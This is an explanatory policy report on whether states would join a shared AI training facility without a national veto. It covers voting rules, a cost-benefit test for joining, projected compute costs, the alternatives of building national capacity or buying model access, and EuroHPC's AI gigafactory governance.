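# Would states join a shared AI training facility without a national veto?

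## What a national veto is and what a state weighs in giving it up

A shared AI training facility is a computing centre, or a group of linked centres, that several states pay for and use together to build advanced AI models. Europe already has a body of roughly this kind, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers jointly, and researchers have proposed larger ones. Any such body needs a rule for deciding what the machines do. One option is a national veto, which lets any one member state block a decision. Without a veto, each member has to expect that it will sometimes be outvoted and have to accept the result, on a technology that matters to its economy and defence.

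### What the members would share

Current AI models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the model has learned. Developers set the weights in a training run, a one-off computation that feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. The stage that needs the most computation takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. The chips, data centres and power used for this work are usually called compute. When the run ends, the weights can be stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model to get answers or work from it, which is called inference.

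*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo that argues for a partnership of mid-sized economies, points out that training costs do not depend on how many users a country has, while inference costs rise in proportion to them. A model costs as much to train for ten million people as for five hundred million, so states can split the training bill, and each new member that pays its way lowers everyone else's share. Inference offers no such saving, because if one member's hospitals and ministries send twice as many queries, somebody has to run roughly twice as many chips for them.

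Training costs are large enough for sharing them to matter. Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the compute for a single frontier training run (one that produces a model at or near the best capability of its time) at about $500 million, and the next generation at $1–10 billion. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for the leading run in 2028, and $20.6 billion for the cluster of machines used for it. Ten equal members would each pay $660 million towards the 2028 run. The total saving is probably bigger, because AI companies spend most of their compute budget on research and development, and the cost of experiments, like that of a training run, doesn't depend on the number of users.

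When one member uses an hour of machine time, the others lose it, so the members have to divide the hours. Each member's portion is its access share. Giving one member a copy of the model weights takes nothing from the others, but a state with no chips at home to run its copy still depends on someone else's chips.

### Four things a veto could cover

A treaty could grant a veto over some decisions but not others, so it helps to distinguish the decisions a member might want to block.

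A national veto could cover the choice of which models the facility trains. A frontier training run may need the whole machine for months, during which members cannot use it to train separate models. A government might object to a model meant for military planning, or to a run whose safety testing it considers inadequate. If that government can block the run by itself, the chips sit idle or are used for less important work.

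A member might also want a say over how the others use their access shares. Suppose ten members each control a tenth of the machine hours, and one uses its share to adapt the common model for border surveillance, which another finds intolerable. A veto here would let the objecting member block part of the other's national programme, which is a much stronger power than a say over joint work.

The members also decide what happens to a finished model. Deployment means using it in a working system, for the members' civil servants or for paying customers. Release means giving outsiders access to the model itself, either through an interface that the developer controls or by publishing the weights (open release). Members cannot undo an open release, because nobody can recall the copies, but they can later reconsider a decision to hold a model back.

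The remaining group of decisions covers the budget, the size of each member's fee, and who else may join. Existing bodies often treat these matters separately from daily business. At ITER, the international fusion project, the European Union holds about 45% of the votes and each of the six other members about 9%, but decisions on the budget, changes to cost shares and new members must be unanimous.

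### Voting rules and what they cost

Under unanimity, every state has an equal vote and can block a decision alone. Majority voting also gives each state one vote, but more than half of them, or a larger share called a supermajority, can bind the rest. Weighted voting gives states unequal votes, usually in proportion to what they pay. A qualified majority is a threshold above half, sometimes applied to two separate counts. In the Council of the European Union, most proposals need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four states must vote against a proposal to block it on the population count, so the three largest cannot do so alone.

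Weighted voting can give a member a veto even when the charter has no veto clause. If a decision needs a fraction *q* of the votes, any member with more than 1 − *q* can block it on its own. Amendments at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) need 85% of the votes, and the United States has a veto because it is the only member with more than 15%, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review by Forethought, a research group that studies joint government AI projects.

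The legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, explain the choice of voting rule as a trade-off between two costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining it takes to get enough states to agree, and they rise with the voting threshold. Exploitation costs are what states lose when others outvote them, and they fall as the threshold rises, because fewer states can end up in the minority. Unanimity eliminates exploitation costs but maximizes decision costs. Posner and Sykes expect lower thresholds in groups whose members have similar interests or put more weight on future gains, as richer states tend to. They find every existing system unsatisfactory, which they attribute mainly to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests, and secondarily to great-power politics.

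That account assumes that the losers of a vote will comply. In a national parliament they mostly do, because courts and police enforce the result, but no such authority enforces a vote among sovereign states. In a formal model without outside enforcement, presented in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, unanimity is the best rule over a wide range of conditions. The lack of enforcement seems to disadvantage members of a shared computing centre especially, because the state that hosts the machines is best placed to ignore a vote it has lost.

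Still, states have given up the veto quite often. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) classifies the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations from the post-war decades. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. In the paper's statistical model, a security purpose raises the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Unanimity is also more likely in small organisations, with a probability of roughly one in two for five founding members and nearer one in four for fifteen. Banks and funds, which cannot work without a few large contributors, overwhelmingly choose weighted votes.

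A shared training facility would probably have few members, obvious military relevance and a heavy reliance on its biggest payers. For that combination, these figures suggest, if anything, a mixture of rules, with weighted votes for routine business and unanimity for the most sensitive matters. The data can't show how common such mixtures are, because Blake and Payton record only the rule each organisation's top body uses for ordinary decisions. It seems clear that large contributors care about how votes are weighted. The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting there.

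### A test for joining

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. A state should join without a veto if

*pV* − *f* − *L* > *O*

Here *V* is the value of the state's access share, including its copy of any model the body trains, and *p* is the probability that the body honours that share even in a political dispute. A state with a high *p* has assured access. The state's fee is *f*. *L* is its expected loss from being outvoted, calculated by multiplying the chance of losing each kind of decision by the damage from losing it, then adding up the results. *O* is the outside option, the net value of the best the state can do without joining, whether that is building alone, buying access to a foreign company's models, or using openly released ones.

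In an invented example, the access share is worth 100, the fee is 40, the expected loss from lost votes is 10 and the outside option is worth 30. At *p* = 0.9, membership yields 90 − 40 − 10 = 40, and the state joins. At *p* = 0.75 it yields 25, and the state stays out even though the voting rule is the same. The break-even point is *p* = 0.8. With a share this valuable, that modest increase in doubt about delivery lowers the value of membership by 15. Doubling the expected loss from votes at *p* = 0.9 would lower it by 10, from 40 to 30, and leave the state indifferent.

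In practice governments would have to guess at *p* and *L*, and their guesses would differ. A small state that usually agrees with the majority has a low *L* even with hardly any votes, while a large contributor with unusual aims may have a high one. A state can also hedge by building national capacity while it is a member, which improves its outside option if things go wrong but means paying for both the shared facility and its own capacity in the meantime.

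If the state has a veto, its *L* falls to about zero on the decisions the veto covers. But a treaty that gives one member a veto will normally give one to every member, so the state takes on a new loss, *D*, when others block, delay or weaken decisions it wanted. The value of the veto rule to that state is *L* − *D*, which can easily be negative.

Blake and Payton recount that during the 2011 Libya campaign, Turkey and France disagreed over who should have political control, and Turkey used NATO's consensus rule to block the alliance's operational planning. France had the same veto, but it didn't help because a veto can only block a plan.

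The loss grows with membership. If each other member has an independent 5% chance of blocking a given project, a project in a body of ten has a 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63%, chance of going ahead. In a body of twenty, the chance is about 38%. These figures are probably too low, because real members bargain, trade favours and avoid blocking everything they dislike, but bargaining also takes time, during which competing models grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year. If that pace held, a training run delayed for a year by a dispute would start at a fifth of the size of its newest rivals.

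*L* and *D* also differ between the four kinds of decision. A general veto over training runs looks harmful, since any member could block any run and delay reduces the value of the whole investment. A veto over other members' access shares is arguably worse, because any neighbour could freeze the hours a state has paid for, which lowers *p* for everyone. A veto over open release is easier to justify, because a wrong release is permanent, and blocking a release does less harm when members can still use the model themselves. The same is true of a veto over fees, because votes on fees are infrequent and a hostile majority could do a great deal of damage by raising them. This roughly matches existing practice, as Forethought observes that the strictest voting rules usually concern money, security and treaty amendments.

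### What could stand in for a veto

A state that gives up its veto can ask for other protections. Five come up repeatedly, and each addresses a different part of the test.

The simplest is a reserved access share, a fixed fraction of the machine hours that the member can use as it likes without a vote. This protects *V* against a hostile majority for any work that fits inside the share, such as inference, training smaller research models or adapting a common model to national needs. It can't protect a frontier run that needs the whole cluster.

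A treaty that limits a body's purpose rules out some decisions before anyone votes. States have long accepted majority rule in bodies with a narrow scope. The international technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries dropped unanimity partly because their scope was narrow, and powerful states tolerate one-state-one-vote in the UN General Assembly because its resolutions don't bind them. For AI, such a limit is hard to draft. A clause can bar the body from training a weapons model, but a general-purpose model trained for science may also be useful to an army, so the limit has to cover use as well as training.

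Opt-outs let the majority proceed without the objector. At the World Trade Organization, changes to obligations do not bind members who reject them. A compute treaty could let a member withhold its money and computing time from a particular training run, though that member would presumably not receive the resulting weights. Opting out would spare the member the cost of the run and complicity in it, but would not protect it from the consequences if a dangerous model's weights became public.

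Hosting the machines gives a state something close to a physical veto, because it can cut the power or deny entry. This raises *p* considerably for the host but lowers it for the other states, since one government can then block their hours on the machines. The body can avoid this by spreading its sites over several countries, though any host could still stop a run that needs all the sites together.

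The last device is a right to leave, for which there is both a worked-out theory and some data. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans model a body with a core of states that can win any vote and a weak group that cannot. Suppose a weak member gains 5 from the founding deal and would lose 3 by leaving in breach of the treaty. With neither a veto nor an exit right, the core can push through harmful policies until the member is at −3, the point at which leaving is no worse than staying. A state that foresees this won't join. A veto would let the member keep its 5, while a free exit right would let the core push it down only to 0.

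In this model, the right to exit guarantees that a member ends up no worse off than if it had never joined, but it doesn't protect the gains from membership. This is also why a core that can dictate terms prefers to offer exit when the gains are large. The game assumes that everyone knows everyone's payoffs and that the core fully exploits its position. Daßler and colleagues acknowledge that real majorities are likely to be more restrained.

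Actual treaties fit this pattern. Among the 264 organisations in their data, exit clauses appear in 41% of those with unanimity, 57% of those with majority voting and 77% of those with weighted votes. This is a correlation between two choices that founders make at the same time, and the working paper does not claim that one causes the other. The published version, *Insuring the Weak* (2024), describes veto and exit rights as "functional substitutes". When the IMF was set up with weighted votes, an adviser to the US State Department reasoned that small nations' freedom to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the large voters (quoted in Daßler and colleagues, *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*).

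However, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914 and finds that states typically leave for strategic reasons and suffer losses when they do. In the game, any loss from using the exit right lowers the floor by the same amount. That loss would be large in a compute body, because the departing member's money has already been spent on chips in another country. An exit right is therefore worth much more if the member can leave with hardware, a refund or a copy of the weights.

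A state that leaves with a copy of the newest model's weights keeps much of what it paid for and may escape the common rules on the model's use. The game includes this as the gain from leaving while the others remain bound. If that gain is larger than the value of staying, members would use an exit right as soon as they had one. The founders then do better to refuse the exit right and offer a veto instead, as long as a state would still lose a lot by leaving without that right.

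## Building national training capacity: what it costs, how long it takes and what it buys

Building alone gives a state more control than any other alternative to joining a shared facility, because no other government has a vote on how the machines are used. It also costs the most. A government deciding whether to join therefore needs to estimate how much capability its own money would buy and how long that capability would take to build.

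### The projected bill, checked against 2026

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of a training run and the cost of a cluster. The first is like a rental charge, covering electricity and the part of the chips' working life that the run uses up. The second is the purchase price of all the cluster's hardware, which a state building alone has to pay before it can train anything.

| Projected cost, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
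|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.48 | 1.15 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Both rows extend a past trend from a single starting point. The training row starts with an estimate for Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and multiplies it by 2.4 each year, the growth rate from 2016 to 2024. The cluster row starts with the hardware used for the earlier Grok-3 and grows 1.9-fold a year, the rate from 2019 to 2025. Neither row includes salaries, and neither is an annual budget, since a leading company may pay for several such projects in a year. The memo repeats a warning from the suppliers of its baselines that their method "lacks reliability or has significant limitations". It also lists other forecasts, some much higher. For example, Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026.

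The memo's 2026 figure for training runs now looks too high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts public cost estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates may omit some expensive runs, because outsiders have had little data on closed models since early 2025.

The memo expected the leading cluster to cost roughly $20 billion in 2028, which looks much too low. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks data centre construction through satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a large site at about $30 billion per gigawatt of power, including land and buildings. About two thirds of that is computing hardware, so a one-gigawatt site holds roughly $20 billion of it. Epoch AI forecast that five American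 sites would pass one gigawatt in 2026, two years before the memo expected even the leading cluster to cost that much.

Faster growth than the memo assumed explains only a small part of its forecasting error. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending on the record site would still grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the memo's $3 billion starting point would reach only about $7.5 billion in 2026. The starting point was also soon out of date, because the record site's computing power more than doubled between February and December 2025. Epoch AI forecasts that Microsoft's Fairwater site alone will cost more than $100 billion when complete.

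Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, and expects one Microsoft site to be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A state that budgets only for the final training run is therefore planning for a small part of what the leading developers do.

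### What the leaders have

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That would pay for a hundred $500 million training runs, although a good part of the money goes to inference for customers. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year.

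The memo puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. These shares come from a database of known clusters, and the clusters in the memo's chart total only about 1.4 million H100 equivalents across the United States, China and the rest of the G7. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had received roughly 15 million by late 2025, so the shares are based on less than a tenth of the total stock, and any one country's true share could be quite different. The ranking is probably right, given how many of the largest sites are American.

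Epoch AI's best guess is that the five best-equipped AI developers had access to less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. So a state with money can still find chips to buy or rent for now. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### Build times and existing sites

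Epoch AI found that large American sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Its later summary, *AI data centers*, says that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Experienced, well-funded companies achieved these times, and the 1 to 3.6 years exclude earlier work such as finding a site, getting permits and arranging a grid connection. A government also has to pass a budget and run a tender, so two years from the decision seems optimistic for a first national site.

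If the largest site keeps doubling in size every seven months, it will be nearly eleven times as large in two years. A state that spends those two years building a site to match today's largest will open one about a tenth the size of the new record holder. The trend may not last that long, and a slowdown would help latecomers. Epoch AI points out that once the top companies use most of the world's chips, they can keep up their fourfold annual growth only if total investment more than doubles every year, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

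Several large sites outside the United States and China are already open or under construction, but a site on a country's territory doesn't necessarily belong to a national programme. The largest that Epoch AI tracks is Stargate UAE, which had no working capacity in June 2025. Epoch AI projects that it will have 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028. G42, an Emirati company, owns the site, but the listed user is OpenAI. At Sines in Portugal, the cloud company Nscale's site grew from nothing in October 2024 to 32,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026, with 470,000 projected for September 2027. Its listed user is Microsoft. On the Indonesian island of Batam, the American company Oracle owns a site of about 84,000 H100 equivalents.

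These hosts gain investment and could cut the power in a crisis. Normally, though, the computing time belongs to the customer, so the host gains only the training capacity that the contract reserves for it. Publicly owned machines are much smaller. Germany's Jupiter, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, has 24,000 chips, while Meta's Prometheus, the largest site on record in May 2026, had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s.

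*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, on outside estimates, no developer based in a middle power had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Middle powers are states with real AI talent or money, but too little to match the United States or China alone. A Californian law treats models above the 10^26 threshold as frontier. The closest developers were Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, both private companies.

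### Whether less compute is enough

Four months later, that line had become a poor test of who is at the frontier. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these lower-compute models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

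Many mid-sized states could afford one training run of 10^26 operations, which would cost roughly $170 million in chip rental. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If the run gets 40% of that in practice, it needs about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for three months. The cost estimate assumes a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Jupiter could finish the run in about four months if its chips matched H100s and nobody else used the machine.

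Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 training operations, and perhaps its newest Opus model did too, according to a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion started by backslashN (2026). But even the smaller Claude models seem to be well ahead of anything a middle power has trained, so something other than the size of the final training run must explain much of the gap.

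Better methods explain much of the efficiency. Kaplan attributes it to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how developers design and train models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts results from many tests on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that knows the new methods could train a model next year for under $30 million that would cost $170 million to train this year.

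Some of these gains come after pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining score but reached 130, 133 and 140 points on the company's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 points to o3's 149. The two companies measure pretraining on different data, so scores are only loosely comparable between them, but each comparison here is between models from the same company.

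A state may still need a giant cluster even if the final training run is cheap. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running large numbers of experiments, which use compute. The final run is cheap partly because the company has already paid for those experiments.

A state with a small cluster would have to get most of its methods from elsewhere. Epoch AI describes three ways for developers with little compute to keep up: developing better algorithms and data faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' innovations, and training on the output of the leaders' models. Only the first offers a chance of overtaking the leaders.

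ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. A middle power would probably lag further, since China has far more compute and many more experienced developers. So a national programme can probably produce a respectable model, somewhat behind the frontier, for a few hundred million dollars, as long as it can keep copying the leaders' work.

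### What ownership does not secure

The chips for frontier-scale computing come from abroad. In practice they are American-designed, as the memo concedes, and its own plan assumes that members can keep buying them. Washington controls exports of the most advanced ones. If it banned sales, chips already installed would keep working, so the damage would be gradual. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers in which performance per chip improved 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, a new chip will be about six and a half times as fast as one bought four years earlier, and a state that cannot renew its cluster will fall behind even if its existing chips still work.

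A shared facility would also depend on American chips, so that dependence is a weak reason to prefer either path. A group of ten states might get better terms as a larger customer, but it would also be a more visible target for restrictions. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) regards dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. It suggests four strategies: sharing sovereignty with other countries, specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two powers, and mixing suppliers.

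Electricity is at least under national control, but a government can't always provide it quickly. A one-gigawatt site draws as much power as around a million American homes and uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours in a year of constant operation. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% to what the computing equipment needs. A state with spare generating capacity and a strong grid has an advantage, because without them it may be unable to power the chips it owns.

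Staff are harder to secure than either, because they can leave. Meta had plenty of compute and data but seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers, according to Abecassis and colleagues. In 2025 it responded with very large pay offers. A national laboratory on civil-service salaries would recruit from the same pool, and the projected training costs above exclude the pay it would have to offer.

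### Buying access to closed models

Most governments will compare building with something much cheaper, which is paying a foreign company to run its model for them. The upfront cost is low and the buyer needs no training cluster. The memo puts imported closed models several months behind the frontier. It describes national champions as behind the frontier too, without estimating by how much. (Openly released models are another cheap route, with a different set of risks.)

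The weakness is that the supplier can restrict, degrade or end the service, by choice or on its government's orders. It may also be able to copy sensitive data. According to the memo, public services are especially exposed because citizens can't switch to another tax office, whereas a company can switch suppliers when a dependency becomes a problem.

Buyers also depend on the supplier's willingness to sell its best models. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that both companies already had models far more powerful than their public ones. If the companies did this, customers could not buy the strongest models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back, so it is unclear what will happen.

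Withholding models would hurt a national programme as well. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The same should apply to a middle power that relies on learning from leading developers' models, so buying access and building a small cluster are likely to lose value together. A shared facility that relied on those models would also suffer, though less so if it could run more experiments of its own.

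A slowdown in training by the leading companies would give states that build slowly more time to catch up. Kaplan's post responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that could lead to such a slowdown if those companies adopted it and kept to it. Each company would commit to capability limits and cross them only once its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

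### One billion euros a year, alone or in a group of ten

A state that can spend €1 billion a year could build a national site or share one equally with nine similar states. If either path commits three years of budgets to construction, the state alone has €3 billion and the group has €30 billion. Assuming that a euro is worth a dollar and that prices stay at $30 billion per gigawatt, the state alone could cover 15% of the cost of the memo's $20.6 billion 2028 cluster, and the group could cover 146%. For a $100 billion site like Fairwater, the shares are 3% and 30%. On the evidence from 2026, even ten members would not own a leading site in 2028, but they could afford one that would have led in 2026.

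To account for delays, we assume that both paths start in January 2027 and that building takes 24 months on each, but that the group first needs 12 months to agree on a treaty. We scale the number of chips from Meta's Prometheus, which had 760,000 H100 equivalents at about one gigawatt.

| | Alone | Ten members |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed (assumed) | €3 billion | €30 billion |
| Treaty delay (assumed) | none | 12 months |
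| Construction (assumed) | 24 months | 24 months |
| Size in H100 equivalents | 76,000 | 760,000 |
| When a site of about that size led the world | August 2024 | May 2026 |
| Opening date | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| Months behind the leading site | 53 | 44 |

A tenth of the shared site is 76,000 H100 equivalents, so the state gets about the same number of machine hours either way. The group's advantage is that it can put all the hours into one large run. The record took 21 months to grow about tenfold, so we treat tenfold size as a 21-month lead here. The treaty takes 12 of those months, which leaves a lead of 9 months.

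If a model from a leading site is worth €4 billion a year to the state, and each month of lag takes €50 million off that, the national site yields €1.35 billion a year. Subtracting its €1 billion cost leaves €350 million, which is *O* in the test for joining. The shared site yields €1.8 billion, which is *V*. With an assumed 90% chance that the body honours the state's share, *pV* is €1.62 billion, or €620 million after a €1 billion fee. Building alone therefore wins if *L*, the expected loss from being outvoted, is more than €270 million a year. A 27% annual chance of losing a vote that does €1 billion of damage would reach that threshold.

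The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. Each extra month of negotiation lowers it by €45 million, so a treaty that takes 18 months instead of 12 leaves the state indifferent between joining and building alone, even if it never loses a vote. A fall in *p* from 90% to 75% has the same effect. The example also assumes that hardware determines how good a model is, but the evidence on algorithms casts doubt on this. If borrowed methods made up for half of the 21-month difference due to size, the treaty delay would outweigh the rest, and building alone would be better even if the state never lost a vote.

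Buying access is a stronger alternative than either. Suppose it also costs €1 billion a year, the models on sale are six months behind the frontier, and a state gets nothing if the supplier cuts it off. The service would be worth €3.7 billion a year while it lasts. If the chance of keeping access is above about 44%, buying is better than joining the shared site, even one where the state never loses a vote. A government that joins a shared facility on these terms must either have serious doubts about its supplier or expect the models on sale to fall further behind. If companies kept their best models for internal use and the models on sale fell two years behind, the break-even chance would rise to about 58%.

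## EuroHPC and the AI gigafactories: a shared compute body without a general national veto

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is the closest existing thing to a shared AI training facility. The EU founded it in 2018 to buy supercomputers and give researchers, companies and public authorities time on them. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides, lists 37 participating states. They are the 27 EU members and ten others, such as Norway and Turkey. A Governing Board takes the main decisions. Every participating state has a seat on it, as does the European Commission, the EU's executive, which votes on behalf of the Union.

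### What the 2026 Regulation added

EuroHPC's existing machines are small by AI industry standards. In January 2026 the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which lets EuroHPC support much larger sites called AI gigafactories. Each needs at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful of Europe's "AI factories", the AI centres built around EuroHPC's supercomputers.

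A consortium of companies, sometimes with public partners, will finance and build each AI gigafactory and sell its computing time. EuroHPC won't build or run the sites. The Union can pay for up to 17% of the computing equipment or buy computing time in advance up to the same value, and one or more states must at least match its contribution. The current tender uses advance purchase. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put the cost of a site at €4–5 billion or more and limit the public role to that of an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose orders make the investment less risky.

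| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1, H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2, H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Union money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further Union money per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The members share a purchasing scheme but don't train a common model. Each buyer decides how to use its own computing hours, so the Board never votes on whether a particular training run should go ahead.

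This design gives up much of the benefit of pooling. Seven sites of the minimum full size would together have 600,000 H100 equivalents, fewer than Meta's Prometheus had in May 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission hopes to raise at least €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public. That is as much as the ten states in the example above put into a single site. Bidders may build more than the minimum, but the scheme does not require the seven consortia to combine their machines for one large run.

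### Who can block the programme

The voting rules are in EuroHPC's statutes, which the Council of the European Union (2021) attached to Regulation 2021/1173 and amended in 2026. Board members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, and the Union holds 50% of the votes as a single block.

For gigafactories, the same voting rule applies to the strategic programme, the yearly work plan, the launch of tenders, the choice of consortia, the conditions for using the Union's computing hours and any joint contracts for chips. Each decision needs the Union's vote plus a qualified majority of the participating states that are EU members. That majority must meet the Council's usual thresholds of 55% of states (15 if all 27 take part) and 65% of population.

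No state can block such a decision alone. Blocking takes either thirteen states or states with more than 35% of the population. Germany, the largest member, has a little under 19%. Germany and France together have about 34%, so they could block a decision if the Netherlands, with about 4%, joined them. EuroHPC's statutes omit the Council's rule that a blocking minority must include at least four states, so the largest states have slightly more blocking power here than in ordinary EU lawmaking.

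The Commission can block any of these decisions, since none can pass without the Union's vote, but it can't pass anything alone. No national government has such a veto.

The ten participants from outside the EU have no vote on the gigafactory programme and can't host a site. They do vote on general administration, including the administrative budget and the admission of members. Those decisions need the support of the Union and at least half of the participating states, each with an equal vote. So a single state can't block a new member from joining EuroHPC, though it can at ITER.

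The Council can change even the voting rules without unanimity, because the EU treaty articles behind the Regulation let it act by qualified majority. A government could therefore, in principle, be bound by new statutes it had opposed. A note from the Council's secretariat, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), records that national delegations discussed the amendment at six meetings between July and November 2025. They adjusted the voting rights, tightened the safeguards on outside companies and allowed sites spread over several countries. No delegation objected to the final version, and the Council adopted it six months after the Commission's proposal.

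A group of states outside the EU probably couldn't move so fast, because EU members already have common courts, a common budget and decades of experience of being outvoted. The Regulation also gives the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over the agreements for each site, so a host that ignored its obligations could face a binding judgment. The earlier worry that a host might ignore a lost vote is therefore weaker here than in a new partnership between, say, Canada, Japan and Germany.

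### How the largest payer can block decisions at its own site

Each gigafactory also has a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund that site. The Board uses a different voting rule for decisions relating to this body. The Union still has half the votes, but the states divide the other half in proportion to the money they have committed to the site. A decision needs at least 75% of all votes, and absent members count as votes against.

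With that threshold, any member with more than 25% of the votes can block a decision. The states together hold only half of the votes, so a state passes 25% when it pays more than half of the states' contribution to the site.

The tender documents give an example in which two states raise the €200 million needed for a large site by paying €120 million and €80 million. The table adds other splits.

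| National money for the site | Share of all votes | States that can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| One state pays everything | 50% | That state |
| €120 million and €80 million | 30% and 20% | The larger payer |
| €101 million and €99 million | 25.25% and 24.75% | The larger payer |
| €100 million each from two states | 25% each | Neither |
| Equal amounts from three states | 16.7% each | None |

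If two states contribute equally to a site, neither has a veto, but an extra million euros from one of them would give that state one. This could matter for Portugal, which has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain. The states could write a different arrangement into their own agreements, but they would have to consider it before settling how much each contributes.

A state can also lose its veto as a site grows. Suppose France alone provides the €100 million of national money for the first phase of a medium site, which gives it 50% of the votes. If the second phase goes ahead in full, the states must provide another €400 million. If France pays €100 million of that and its partners pay €300 million, France will have contributed €200 million of the €500 million of national money. Its share of the votes falls to 20%, and the Commission and the partners can outvote it on a site in its own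 country.

States already knew this rule, because the 2021 statutes apply the same formula to each EuroHPC supercomputer. Contributions in kind also earn votes for a supercomputer, but only money earns votes for a gigafactory. A gigafactory host therefore gets no extra votes for offering cheap land or a grid connection.

How much is the veto worth? The site's operator needs the governance body's approval in advance for three kinds of change:

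- access agreements with entities from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the Union's security, autonomy or strategic interests
- major changes to the site's ownership, control or finances, including moving critical assets out of the EU
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose

These mostly stop the site from becoming something other than what the state paid for. They don't cover the daily allocation of machine time, which the Regulation leaves to the consortium. It is also somewhat unclear how far the 75% rule extends. It applies to the Board's decisions about the governance body, but the Regulation leaves the body's own working arrangements to the agreement for each site. Those arrangements could give a minority funder more protection or a majority funder less.

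### What an outvoted state keeps

A state's main protection is its access share. The states and the Union each receive hours in direct proportion to what they pay, and the Regulation gives the Board no power to decide how a state uses the hours it has bought. This keeps *L* low in the test for joining, because most of what a state gets from the scheme never comes up for a vote.

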